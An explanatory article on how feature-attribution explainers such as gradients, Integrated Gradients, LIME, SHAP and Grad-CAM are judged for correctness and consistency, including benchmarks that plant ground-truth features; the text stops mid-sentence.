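# Correctness and Consistency of Explainers: Testing Whether Explanations Identify the Inputs That Drive a Prediction

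## What explainers do, and what correctness and consistency mean

A trained model is a function whose parameters have been fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, and returns a prediction, such as a class label, a probability or a price. Features are the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words or tokens of a text, the time points of a signal or the columns of a table. A large neural network uses so many intermediate calculations to make a prediction that people can't tell which features mattered by reading its parameters. An explainer is a method that tries to identify those features for a single prediction, usually after training.

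Most explainers return an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a model that prices a house at 600,000 where the average is 500,000. The attribution splits the extra 100,000 among three features. Its size adds 40,000, its location adds 80,000, and its below-average condition takes away 20,000.

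We can't tell from those numbers alone whether they are right, and another explainer may well split the same 100,000 differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order.

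Researchers judge explainers by properties that an explanation should have. Correctness is the degree to which an explanation identifies the features that drive the prediction. Consistency is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the prediction. Both terms also have competing definitions.

### Six explainers and a toy model

The toy model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃ has three features, and we can see from the formula how it works. At the input x = (1, 3, 5), it predicts 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. The feature x₃ has the largest value but no influence on the prediction.

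The cheapest explainer is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves and the others stay put:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i. For the toy model, the gradient is (2, 1, 0). For images, people usually display the gradient as a heatmap called a saliency map, often after dropping the signs. The method works poorly where the output has saturated, or levelled off, for example at a probability close to 1. The gradient there is near zero even for the features that pushed the output to that level.

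Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This gives (2, 3, 0). Both explainers correctly give x₃ a score of zero, but x₁ ranks highest under the gradient and x₂ under gradient times input. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature increased by one unit, while gradient times input measures how much of the 5 each term contributes.

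Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a route. It starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, moves in a straight line to x, and averages the gradient on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Since the toy model has the same gradient everywhere, a baseline of zeros makes Integrated Gradients equal to gradient times input, and the scores (2, 3, 0) add up to the prediction of 5. Another baseline would give other scores. The plain gradient scores add up to 3, which has no particular meaning.

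LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

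Σ π(z) · (f(x(z)) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z records which features a copy keeps, x(z) is the copy, π(z) is its weight, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and the sum runs over all the copies. What LIME returns for the toy model depends on how it alters the input. If it switches features off by setting them to zero, the copies follow 2z₁ + 3z₂ and the coefficients are (2, 3, 0), leaving the penalty aside. If it jiggles the raw values and fits a line to those, it recovers the slopes (2, 1, 0). One explainer can thus land on either side of the disagreement.

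Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who cooperate. For an explainer, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. A value function v(S) fixes what counts as the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The features then join one by one, in every possible order, and the Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on v at the moment it joins:

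φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and d is the number of features. Suppose v is computed by setting every unknown feature of the toy model to zero. Then adding x₁ to any set raises v by 2, adding x₂ raises it by 3, and adding x₃ leaves it unchanged, so the Shapley values are (2, 3, 0). In a model whose features interact, the effect of adding a feature would depend on which others were already in the set, and the Shapley value would average these different effects.

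Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every possible set of features, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values with less computation. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples sets of features and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, so it is similar to LIME with one particular choice of weights. Researchers still disagree about which value function SHAP should use.

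Grad-CAM works on networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns and store what they find in grids, the feature maps. For a given class, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map Aᵏ to obtain a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ), where αₖ is the mean of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the map

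The result is a coarse heatmap, which the program stretches to the size of the image. Grad-CAM scores regions and does not divide the prediction among individual pixels. The toy model has no convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

### Correctness, plausibility and accuracy

Many papers use "faithfulness" or "fidelity" for what others call "correctness." Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The same property is called "robustness" in one paper, "stability" in another and "fidelity" in a third.

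Two large reviews list the properties of a good explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduce an explainer, and lists twelve properties. Six concern the explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and the complexity of the features it uses. The other six concern its presentation and how well it suits its user. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose tests for explanations and sorts the tests into 41 groups. It lists seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

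Nauta and colleagues define a correct explanation as one that contains "nothing but the truth" about the model, and they treat completeness, "the whole truth", as a separate property. An explanation of the toy model that mentions only x₁ would be correct but incomplete, while one with the scores (2, 3, 1) would leave nothing out but include a falsehood. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two properties into one, fidelity, arguing that an explanation misrepresents the model if it omits a key feature or includes an irrelevant one. Their reasoning is sound for attributions, because identifying the features that drive a prediction requires finding them and adding no others.

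Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, is different from correctness. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that relies on spurious features such as the name of the hospital and the patient's zip code. For male patients, the explainer correctly identifies these features. The explanation looks absurd, and doctors become wary of the model. For female patients, the explainer gives a plausible but wrong explanation based on fever and heart rate, so doctors accept predictions they should have questioned.

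A viewer cannot tell such cases apart by looking at a heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of a working or faulty model with a working or faulty explainer. When a heatmap looks sensible, both may be working, or the model may rely on the background while a faulty explainer highlights the object. When it looks odd, one of the two has failed, but the heatmap does not show which. Nauta and colleagues also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may therefore mistake it for the reason the model chose the label "bird".

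Researchers still often judge explanations by eye. One in three papers in the review by Nauta and colleagues supported its explainer only with a few examples that looked reasonable. Formal tests can have the same problem. The largest of the 41 groups of tests in *Unifying VXAI*, with 119 references, compares explanations with data whose right answer was set in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when this answer comes from human annotators who marked what they themselves would look at, the test tends to measure plausibility, because a model may not use the same evidence as a person.

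Correctness is also independent of whether the prediction is true. An explanation can correctly show which features led a model to a wrong prediction. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that an explainer could score high on fidelity for a random predictor. They count this as a limitation because they want explanations to help decide whether a model deserves trust. It is an advantage for judging the explainer, though, because a test that also scored the model's predictions would penalize an explainer for exposing a poor model.

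### Consistency and the other uses of the word

Let T be a transformation of the input that never changes the prediction, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x, and let e(x) be the explanation at x. The explanation is invariant under T if e(T(x)) = e(x). It is equivariant if e(T(x)) = T(e(x)), which means that transforming the input transforms the explanation in the same way. Consistency requires either invariance or equivariance, depending on the form of the explanation.

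Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, illustrate both properties with an electrocardiogram. Suppose a model gives the same diagnosis however far the recording is shifted in time. An explanation that lists the most influential training examples should then stay the same (invariance). An explanation that marks the most important stretch of the signal should still mark the same heartbeat at its new time point (equivariance). In their example of a failure, a model assigned the label "t-shirt" to an image and a transformed copy with exactly the same probability, but Gradient SHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, gave different explanations for the two.

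An explanation can be inconsistent even when the explainer is correct. A model may make the same prediction after an image is transformed but rely on different evidence, in which case a correct explanation has to change. Earlier work treated the model as fixed and examined or adjusted the explainer. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead retrains the model so that the regions it relies on move with the image.

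Stability, a related property, requires similar explanations for slightly different inputs, whose predictions may also differ slightly. Consistency covers changes of any size that leave the model's output unchanged, even a time shift that alters nearly every number in an electrocardiogram. Neither of the two reviews has a separate name for this property, and both use "consistency" to mean something else.

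| What the property asks for | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation identifies the features that drive the prediction | Correctness, with completeness kept apart | Fidelity |
| The explanation looks right to a person | Coherence | Plausibility |
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity | Continuity |
| The same input gets the same explanation on every run | Consistency | Consistency |
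| The explanation holds under changes that leave the prediction alone | Part of continuity | Part of continuity |

The most common other use of "consistency" is repeatability, which means that the same explainer, run again on the same model and input, should return the same explanation. The gradient trivially meets this requirement, but LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can differ. Honegger makes repeatability the first of three axioms of "explanation consistency" and holds that an explainer that needs a fixed random seed to repeat itself does not satisfy it. The other two axioms require that different inputs get different explanations and that similar inputs get similar ones. The toy model shows a problem with requiring different explanations. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 9) differ only in a feature that the model ignores, so a correct explainer should give them the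 same explanation. Honegger recognizes this problem, using the example of a fraud detector whose data include the weather, and has to assume that the model has no such irrelevant features.

Nauta and colleagues also count implementation invariance as part of consistency. Two models that return the same output for every possible input should get the same explanation, even if their code or layers are arranged differently. For example, the toy model can be computed as 2x₁ + x₂ or as x₁ + x₁ + x₂, and the scores should be the same either way. Explainers that use only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two versions, so the requirement matters only for explainers that work through the layers of a network.

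Some researchers go further and require explanations to agree between models that merely learned the same task. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) varies training settings that do not affect the architecture, the data or the task, and checks whether the explanations stay the same, arguing that users do not expect a minor update to change them. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this as a general requirement because different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, and their explanations should then differ. For example, if x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the training data, one training run might produce the model 3x₁ and another the model 3x₂. The two models would agree on every training example, but an explainer that gave both the same attribution would be wrong about at least one of them. Agreement across retrained models is therefore informative about the training procedure, but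 it is a poor test of an explainer unless we already know that the models work alike. Nauta and colleagues report a more careful version, from Atanasova and colleagues, which requires the same explanation only when the models follow the same reasoning path.

Fel and colleagues also compare models trained on one task, but they define consistency in the opposite way. They split the data into parts and train each model with a different part left out. When two models make contradictory predictions for an image, their explanations should differ too, because the same explanation can't account for both predictions.

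A similar rule, applied to inputs in place of models, appears in the work of Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Inputs that get the same explanation should get the same prediction. If "contains a zebra" is the explanation for labelling one photograph as savannah, then every photograph with that explanation should carry the label savannah. They measure this for an input x as the probability

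m(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) ), with x′ drawn from the inputs for which e(x′) = e(x)

and then average over the data. SHAP satisfies the rule perfectly, because its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so equal scores force equal predictions. LIME does not. Nor does the gradient, and the toy model shows why. Its gradient is (2, 1, 0) at every input, whether the prediction is 5 or 500. Dasgupta and colleagues regard the rule as one half of faithfulness, which puts their consistency closer to correctness than to the behaviour of explanations under transformations. The measure also depends on which inputs turn up in use, so an explainer may do well on one population and badly on another.

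The SHAP paper defines its own consistency axiom, which compares two models on the same input. As Sarpong and Commey state it, if a feature adds at least as much to the output in model f′ as in model f, whatever set of other features it joins, then its score in f′ must be no lower than in f. If the toy model changes to 3x₁ + x₂, for example, the score of x₁ must not fall. Under the Shapley value with zeros for unknown features, it rises from 2 to 3. The axiom is a monotonicity condition and does not restrict how scores change when the input changes.

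*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) adds another meaning of consistency, the similarity of explanations across inputs that share a label. This tests a hypothesis about the model as much as it tests the explainer, since there may be several good grounds for predicting the same label.

### A consistent explainer can be wrong, and a correct one inconsistent

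An explainer that returns (0, 0, 1) for every input to the toy model is always wrong, because it gives all the weight to x₃, the one feature that plays no part in the prediction. But its explanation never changes, so it is invariant under every transformation that preserves the prediction. It is also repeatable, stable, independent of how the model is implemented, and consistent across any number of retrained versions. It even satisfies the monotonicity axiom from the SHAP paper, because its scores never decrease. It does violate some other rules. It fails Honegger's requirement that different inputs get different explanations, although a correct explainer also fails this when it gives (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 9) the same explanation. It violates the requirement of Dasgupta and colleagues because it gives the same explanation for inputs with different predictions, and that of Fel and colleagues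 because it gives the same explanation for two models that contradict each other.

An explainer can also be correct without being consistent. Suppose an explainer returns the gradient when x₃ is below 6 and gradient times input otherwise. Its scores are (2, 1, 0) at (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 0) at (1, 3, 9). Both times, only x₁ and x₂ get nonzero scores, so it correctly identifies the features that drive the prediction. But changing x₃ from 5 to 9 reverses the order of x₁ and x₂, even though the change has no effect on the output.

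Crabbé and van der Schaar hold that any explanation that faithfully describes a model must respect the model's symmetries. On that view, the flip proves that something was incorrect. This argument works only if correctness means more than picking out the right features. The scores, or at least their order, must also be right or wrong, and someone then has to determine whether x₁ or x₂ should rank first.

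Dai and colleagues have a test for linear models that treats the model's weights as the truth and counts how many of the explainer's top k features also have the k largest weights. On the toy model, both the gradient and gradient times input score 100 per cent with k = 2. With k = 1, the gradient still scores 100 per cent but gradient times input scores zero, because x₁ has the largest weight. A test that sets each feature to zero instead favours gradient times input when k = 1, because the prediction drops by 2 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂.

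Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two explainers is right is usually ill-posed, because every explainer depends on assumptions about what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Others have proposed ways to make the question well-posed, but they disagree about what it means for a feature to contribute. In the toy model, for example, x₁ has twice the weight of x₂, but x₂ supplies three of the five units in the prediction.

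## The view that a correct explanation finds the features a model was made to use

On ordinary data, researchers don't know which features a model used, so they can't tell which of two conflicting explanations is right. Some get around this by adding a feature to the data, arranging the labels so that no model can be accurate without it, and training a model on the result. If the model is accurate, it must be using that feature, and an explainer that misses it is wrong. This known answer is usually called planted ground truth. Among the tests that compare explanations with a known answer, Dembinsky and colleagues list 50 references that use synthetic data of this kind and 69 that use human annotations.

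*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some images come from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the corner. Since the centre's images show cancer more often, the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. Developers cannot list every possible artefact in advance, so they use explainers to catch such mistakes. But they cannot check that the explainer would reveal the timestamp, because they don't know whether the network uses it.

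Zhou and colleagues impose a deliberately weak requirement. They hold that an explanation is bad under any definition of attribution if it highlights features the model ignores or misses features the model depends on. They don't choose between the definitions behind LIME and SHAP. For the toy model, the gradient and gradient times input both pass, while the constant answer (0, 0, 1) fails.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. An explainer should find the features that influence the prediction, so knowing which features determine the label helps only if we also know that the model learned to use them.

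### How to make a feature indispensable

The procedure of Zhou and colleagues starts from an ordinary dataset with two classes, such as X-rays with and without cancer. First they weaken the link between the images and the labels. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the images can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

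because even a perfect cancer detector would agree with the new labels only in a fraction r of cases. With r = 0.5, the new label is a coin toss and the original content is useless.

Next they change the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image and leaving the negative ones alone. A model that detects the watermark can now be right every time. The change has to be confined to part of the image.

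The effective region of a change is the set of pixels it alters. The joint effective region is the union of the effective regions of the changes used for all classes. The union is necessary because a model can use the absence of a mark to classify an image. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can correctly label an image negative because its top edge is empty, and an explainer that highlights the empty edge is correct.

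Finally, they train a model, check that its accuracy is well above p*, and measure how much of the attribution falls inside the joint effective region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{i=1}^{D} |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the score of feature i and D is the number of features. With r = 0.5 and a nearly perfect model, Attr% should be close to 1 however small the region is. A random heatmap would have an Attr% of about the region's share of the image. Zhou and colleagues also describe the reverse test, adding a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. The added feature's Attr% should fall towards 0 as the model becomes more accurate.

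A model that ignores the planted feature could still exceed p* by luck on a finite test set. For N test images and an observed accuracy p, the probability of this is at most

Σ_{n=⌊pN⌋}^{N} C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)^{N−n}

With 200 test images, r = 0.5 and 95 per cent accuracy, the model has to get at least 190 images right, and the bound is the sum of C(200, n) / 2²⁰⁰ for n from 190 to 200. The binomial coefficients add up to about 2.37 × 10¹⁶, and 2²⁰⁰ is about 1.61 × 10⁶⁰, so the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for luck to be a serious explanation even if we test thousands of models.

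The guarantee weakens quickly as r grows. With r = 0.9, a model that ignores the watermark has up to a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy on 200 images. Even a model that uses the watermark may then base most of its predictions on the original content, so Attr% no longer has a single right value.

### Results for heatmaps, attention and rationales

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs each of several bird species, then paired up species that a network often confuses. They set r to 0.5 and marked the positive class with one of five artefacts: blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark. They trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of species and a random artefact, and kept the 70 per cent that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They then ran five explainers on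 these networks: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

None of the five explainers was consistently close to an Attr% of 1. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random heatmap would score about 40 per cent, so SHAP got roughly halfway from chance to a perfect result. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the type of artefact. The explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can easily hide an existing watermark, but its altered copies are unlikely to create a missing one.

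Zhou and colleagues also tracked Attr% during training. It should rise with accuracy, because a more accurate network must rely more on the artefact. It rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. When they varied how visible the artefacts were, SHAP on watermarks was again the exception, doing better on larger watermarks. This is the less useful direction, because people most need explainers for artefacts they can't easily see.

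In another 120 runs they varied r from 0.5 to 1. To decide what Attr% should be when the original content is also informative, they applied the Shapley value to accuracy, with the artefact and the original content as the two players. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, p with the artefact alone or with both, and at most r with the original content alone. The artefact's share of the total is then at least

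(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

which is 1.5 − r for a perfect model, or 80 per cent at r = 0.7. Many of the heatmaps fell outside this range, including SHAP's for artefacts other than watermarks. This is weaker evidence than the results at r = 0.5. SHAP divides up the prediction for one image, whereas this calculation divides up the accuracy over a whole dataset, and the two need not agree.

Even at r = 0.5, a correct explanation of an accurate model can have an Attr% below 1. For example, a model might compute the score 8w + 2u − 4, where w is 1 for an image with a watermark and 0 for one without, and u is some property of the bird between −1 and 1. The score is positive exactly when there is a watermark, so the model is always right, but u still affects the score. At w = 1 and u = 1, the gradient and gradient times input both give u 20 per cent of the attribution, which correctly describes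 the score. Zhou and colleagues recognize that predictions can depend on uninformative features, and they apply the stricter requirement only to explainers meant to show what contributes to performance. An explainer with an Attr% slightly below 1 may therefore still be correct, though this is hard to argue when the result is near chance.

In text experiments by Zhou and colleagues, attention weights barely singled out the words a model was made to use. Attention weights are numbers, adding up to 1, that a network uses to combine its representations of the words in a text, and people often interpret them as a measure of each word's importance. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. But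 the articles received just 8.6 per cent of the attention, little more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3 per cent. One likely reason is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before it applies attention, so it can detect an article while attending to a different word.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the informative articles came first, one model focused on them almost exclusively, but this pattern did not persist after retraining. Over eleven runs, the informative articles' share averaged 15.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25.7. When they came second, their share averaged 12.0 per cent, about the same as the decoys' share.

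Rationale models did much better. In these models, a selector picks out some of the words and a classifier makes the prediction from those words alone. The selection therefore contains every word the classifier used, though it may also contain words the classifier ignored. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to select between 7 and 15 per cent of the words. Both picked out the articles almost perfectly, except that one version, at the lowest rate, tended to choose the first few words of the review. With decoys, the selections still consisted almost entirely of articles, but the version trained by reinforcement learning often chose decoys and missed informative articles, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the decoys had affected the prediction.

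### Rendered scenes and birds made of parts

Before these benchmarks, researchers often compared heatmaps with the objects in ordinary photographs. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object the model named. Intersection over union, another localisation score, takes all pixels that score above a threshold and divides the area they share with the object by the total area the two cover together.

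Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) list several problems with these scores in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre scores well. Image classifiers also use context, so they may fail to recognize a cow on a beach, or report sheep in an empty green landscape. A correct explanation of such a prediction would highlight the background and get a lower score. Intersection over union also penalizes a heatmap for marking only part of an object, even if the model used only that part.

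Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object matters, so the right heatmap for an image changes with the question. Their dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting and comparing. For the complex questions, they found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they supplied several alternative masks.

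They scored ten explainers on a network that answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Their main measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the same ratio as Attr%, with the object as the region. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer, reached 0.85. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71, the gradient 0.49 and gradient times input 0.43. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst.

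The settings mattered as much as the choice of explainer. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline close to the background colour but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Arras and colleagues chose each explainer's settings by its score on the benchmark, so their figures show how each performs at its best. Someone with a real dataset has no such score to tune by. Object size also made a large difference, with the gradient's score rising from 0.49 to 0.82 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

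Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, planted features at the level of recognizable parts. They designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which gives 2,592 possible birds, and chose 50 of these as species. Because they render the images, they can delete the beak and show what would have been behind it. They also include birds with missing parts in the training data, so a bird without a beak is not a strange input for the model. The importance of part Sⱼ is the change in the model's output when they remove it:

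gⱼ = f(x) − f(x∖Sⱼ)

They rate an explainer's correctness by how well its ranking of the five parts matches the ranking by gⱼ. Correctness was a common weakness across 24 combinations of models and explainers. The explainers tended to find the important areas but could not reliably rank them by importance. The ranking of the explainers themselves also changed with the network architecture, so a ranking obtained on one network may not hold for another.

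### Models with known formulas

Ground truth is also available when researchers write the labelling rule or the model themselves. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) first applied LIME and SHAP to a standard mushroom dataset. The two methods disagreed about the most important feature for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. Because they could not tell from the data which was right, the researchers generated strings of symbols from a grammar and labelled a string positive if it used some rule more than a set number of times. For example, if the limit for the rule that produces "00" is two, 11000000 is positive and the correct explanation is its six zeros. SHAP was more accurate than LIME, and explanations became less accurate as the grammar became more complex. Explanation accuracy was also positively correlated with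 classification accuracy. Because the ground truth comes from the labelling rule, some apparent explainer errors may be model errors.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, avoid that problem by taking the answer from the model. They use models that are sums of separate parts:

F(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x_{Dⱼ})

Each part fⱼ depends on a small set of features Dⱼ, and its value is the exact contribution of that set. The toy model has this form, and its contributions at the input (1, 3, 5) are 2, 3 and 0.

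The comparison is harder when features interact. At the input (2, 3, 4), the model x₁x₂ + x₃ has contributions of 6 from x₁x₂ and 4 from x₃, but an explainer gives separate scores to x₁ and x₂. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm links each part of the model to the explainer's scores for the same features and compares the totals within each linked group. Here it compares the sum of the scores for x₁ and x₂ with 6, so (3, 3, 4) and (100, −94, 4) would both match perfectly. A second measure, the average overlap between the linked sets of features, indicates how coarse the comparison is. It is 1 when every set matches exactly and 0.75 in this example.

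In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), the same researchers tested five explainers on 2,000 synthetic models. Errors grew with the number of features and with the number and complexity of interactions. SHAP did best. On models trained on three real tables, SHAP's cosine distance from the true contributions was at most 0.003 (0 is a perfect match), while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

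SHAP has a built-in advantage in this comparison, however. If it fills in unknown features from background data, exact SHAP values for a linked group always add up to the group's true contribution minus the average of that contribution over the data. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare, so exact SHAP values would have no error on any additive model. The test therefore measures how well the software approximates SHAP values and gives little independent support for SHAP's definition of a contribution. This may also explain why SHAPR, a variant that accounts for correlations between features, did worse than ordinary SHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. When features are correlated, SHAPR can give one feature credit for another's contribution, which counts as an error under their definition.

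### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent benchmarks still find large errors in the same well-known explainers. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, an approach modelled on software unit tests. All the explainers did well on a plain weighted sum but had more trouble with models whose gradient changes abruptly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit linear models, tended to do worse on strongly nonlinear networks.

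A poor result on one of these tests may be due to an explainer's code. DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where some features have no effect on the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues traced this to the version in Captum, a widely used software library, which did not follow the recommendations in the original DeepLIFT paper. When they followed them, the error fell to zero.

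*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used tabular datasets with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the label. The table below shows the percentage of attribution that each explainer gave to the remaining features, which were noise. An explainer that scored all features equally would give them 70 to 75 per cent.

| Explainer | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
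| AGOP-IxG | 6.6 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| SHAP | 16.0 | 40.9 | 49.6 |
| LIME | 17.2 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| Gradient times input | 29.9 | 46.1 | 53.6 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It filters the gradient to keep only the directions that matter most across the training data, then multiplies the result by the input's distance from the average.

These figures probably overstate the explainers' errors. Katakam takes the ground truth from the rule that generated the labels, but the networks learned more than that rule. They reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data even though some of the labels were random, so they must have memorized individual rows, and they may well have used the noise features to do it. Their test accuracy on the two harder tables was only 84 to 85 per cent. An explanation that shows some reliance on noise could be correct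 for such a network, and a filter that removes the noise features from the explanation could make it less correct.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the effect of each change on the trained model, as Hesse and colleagues do. They extend the FunnyBirds approach to black-and-white silhouettes, to tables, and to time series that trace a bird's outline. Their time-series model is not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the ground truth comes from the model's own behaviour. They test nine explainers and find significant limitations.

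Their method for tables lowers one feature by 0.01 and records the change in the output. On the toy model, this ranks x₁ first, while Carmichael and Scheirer's contributions rank x₂ first. So even benchmarks that take their answer directly from the model can rank the important features differently.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used planted ground truth to check other tests of explainers. They placed six kinds of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every shape. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy. They then compared the heatmaps of ten explainers with the true shapes and checked which tests scored the most accurate heatmaps highest. Average Drop, a popular test that hides everything outside the highlighted area, agreed least with the known answer.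 Their own measure of accuracy is also limited, because it gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the whole shape, although a network might tell a circle from a square by a short stretch of the outline.

### Whether an accurate model must use the planted feature

This approach depends on the model using the planted feature, and Zhou and colleagues argue that two earlier benchmarks failed to ensure this. In a benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, every dog appeared on one kind of background and every bird on another, and a correct heatmap was supposed to highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these data, it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal could have been right. In the other benchmark, which used models that classify backgrounds, Yang and Kim expected high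 attribution for a foreground object that was correlated with the label, although the background alone was enough for a perfect prediction.

Cutting a dog out of an image leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a model can still tell from the outline that the image contained a dog. The joint effective region and random labels remove both problems. At r = 0.5, nothing outside the region carries information about the label.

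Arras and colleagues checked their assumption in a different way, using questions about an object's colour, which can only be answered by looking at that object. If the network used the surroundings for other types of question, explanations should match the object better for colour questions. For the three best explainers, the improvement was at most 0.02. This is reassuring but partly circular, because the check uses explainers to validate the benchmark used to evaluate them.

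Balanced backgrounds alone give a weaker guarantee than random labels. Lee and colleagues trained networks on shapes whose backgrounds carried no information about the label. Three explainers placed 94 to 96 per cent of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for a vision transformer, which can combine information from any parts of an image. The transformer's accuracy was 82 per cent, so it may have been using the background to some extent. These figures can't distinguish that possibility from errors in the explainers.

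The doubt disappears if the model is a formula. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the trained network with

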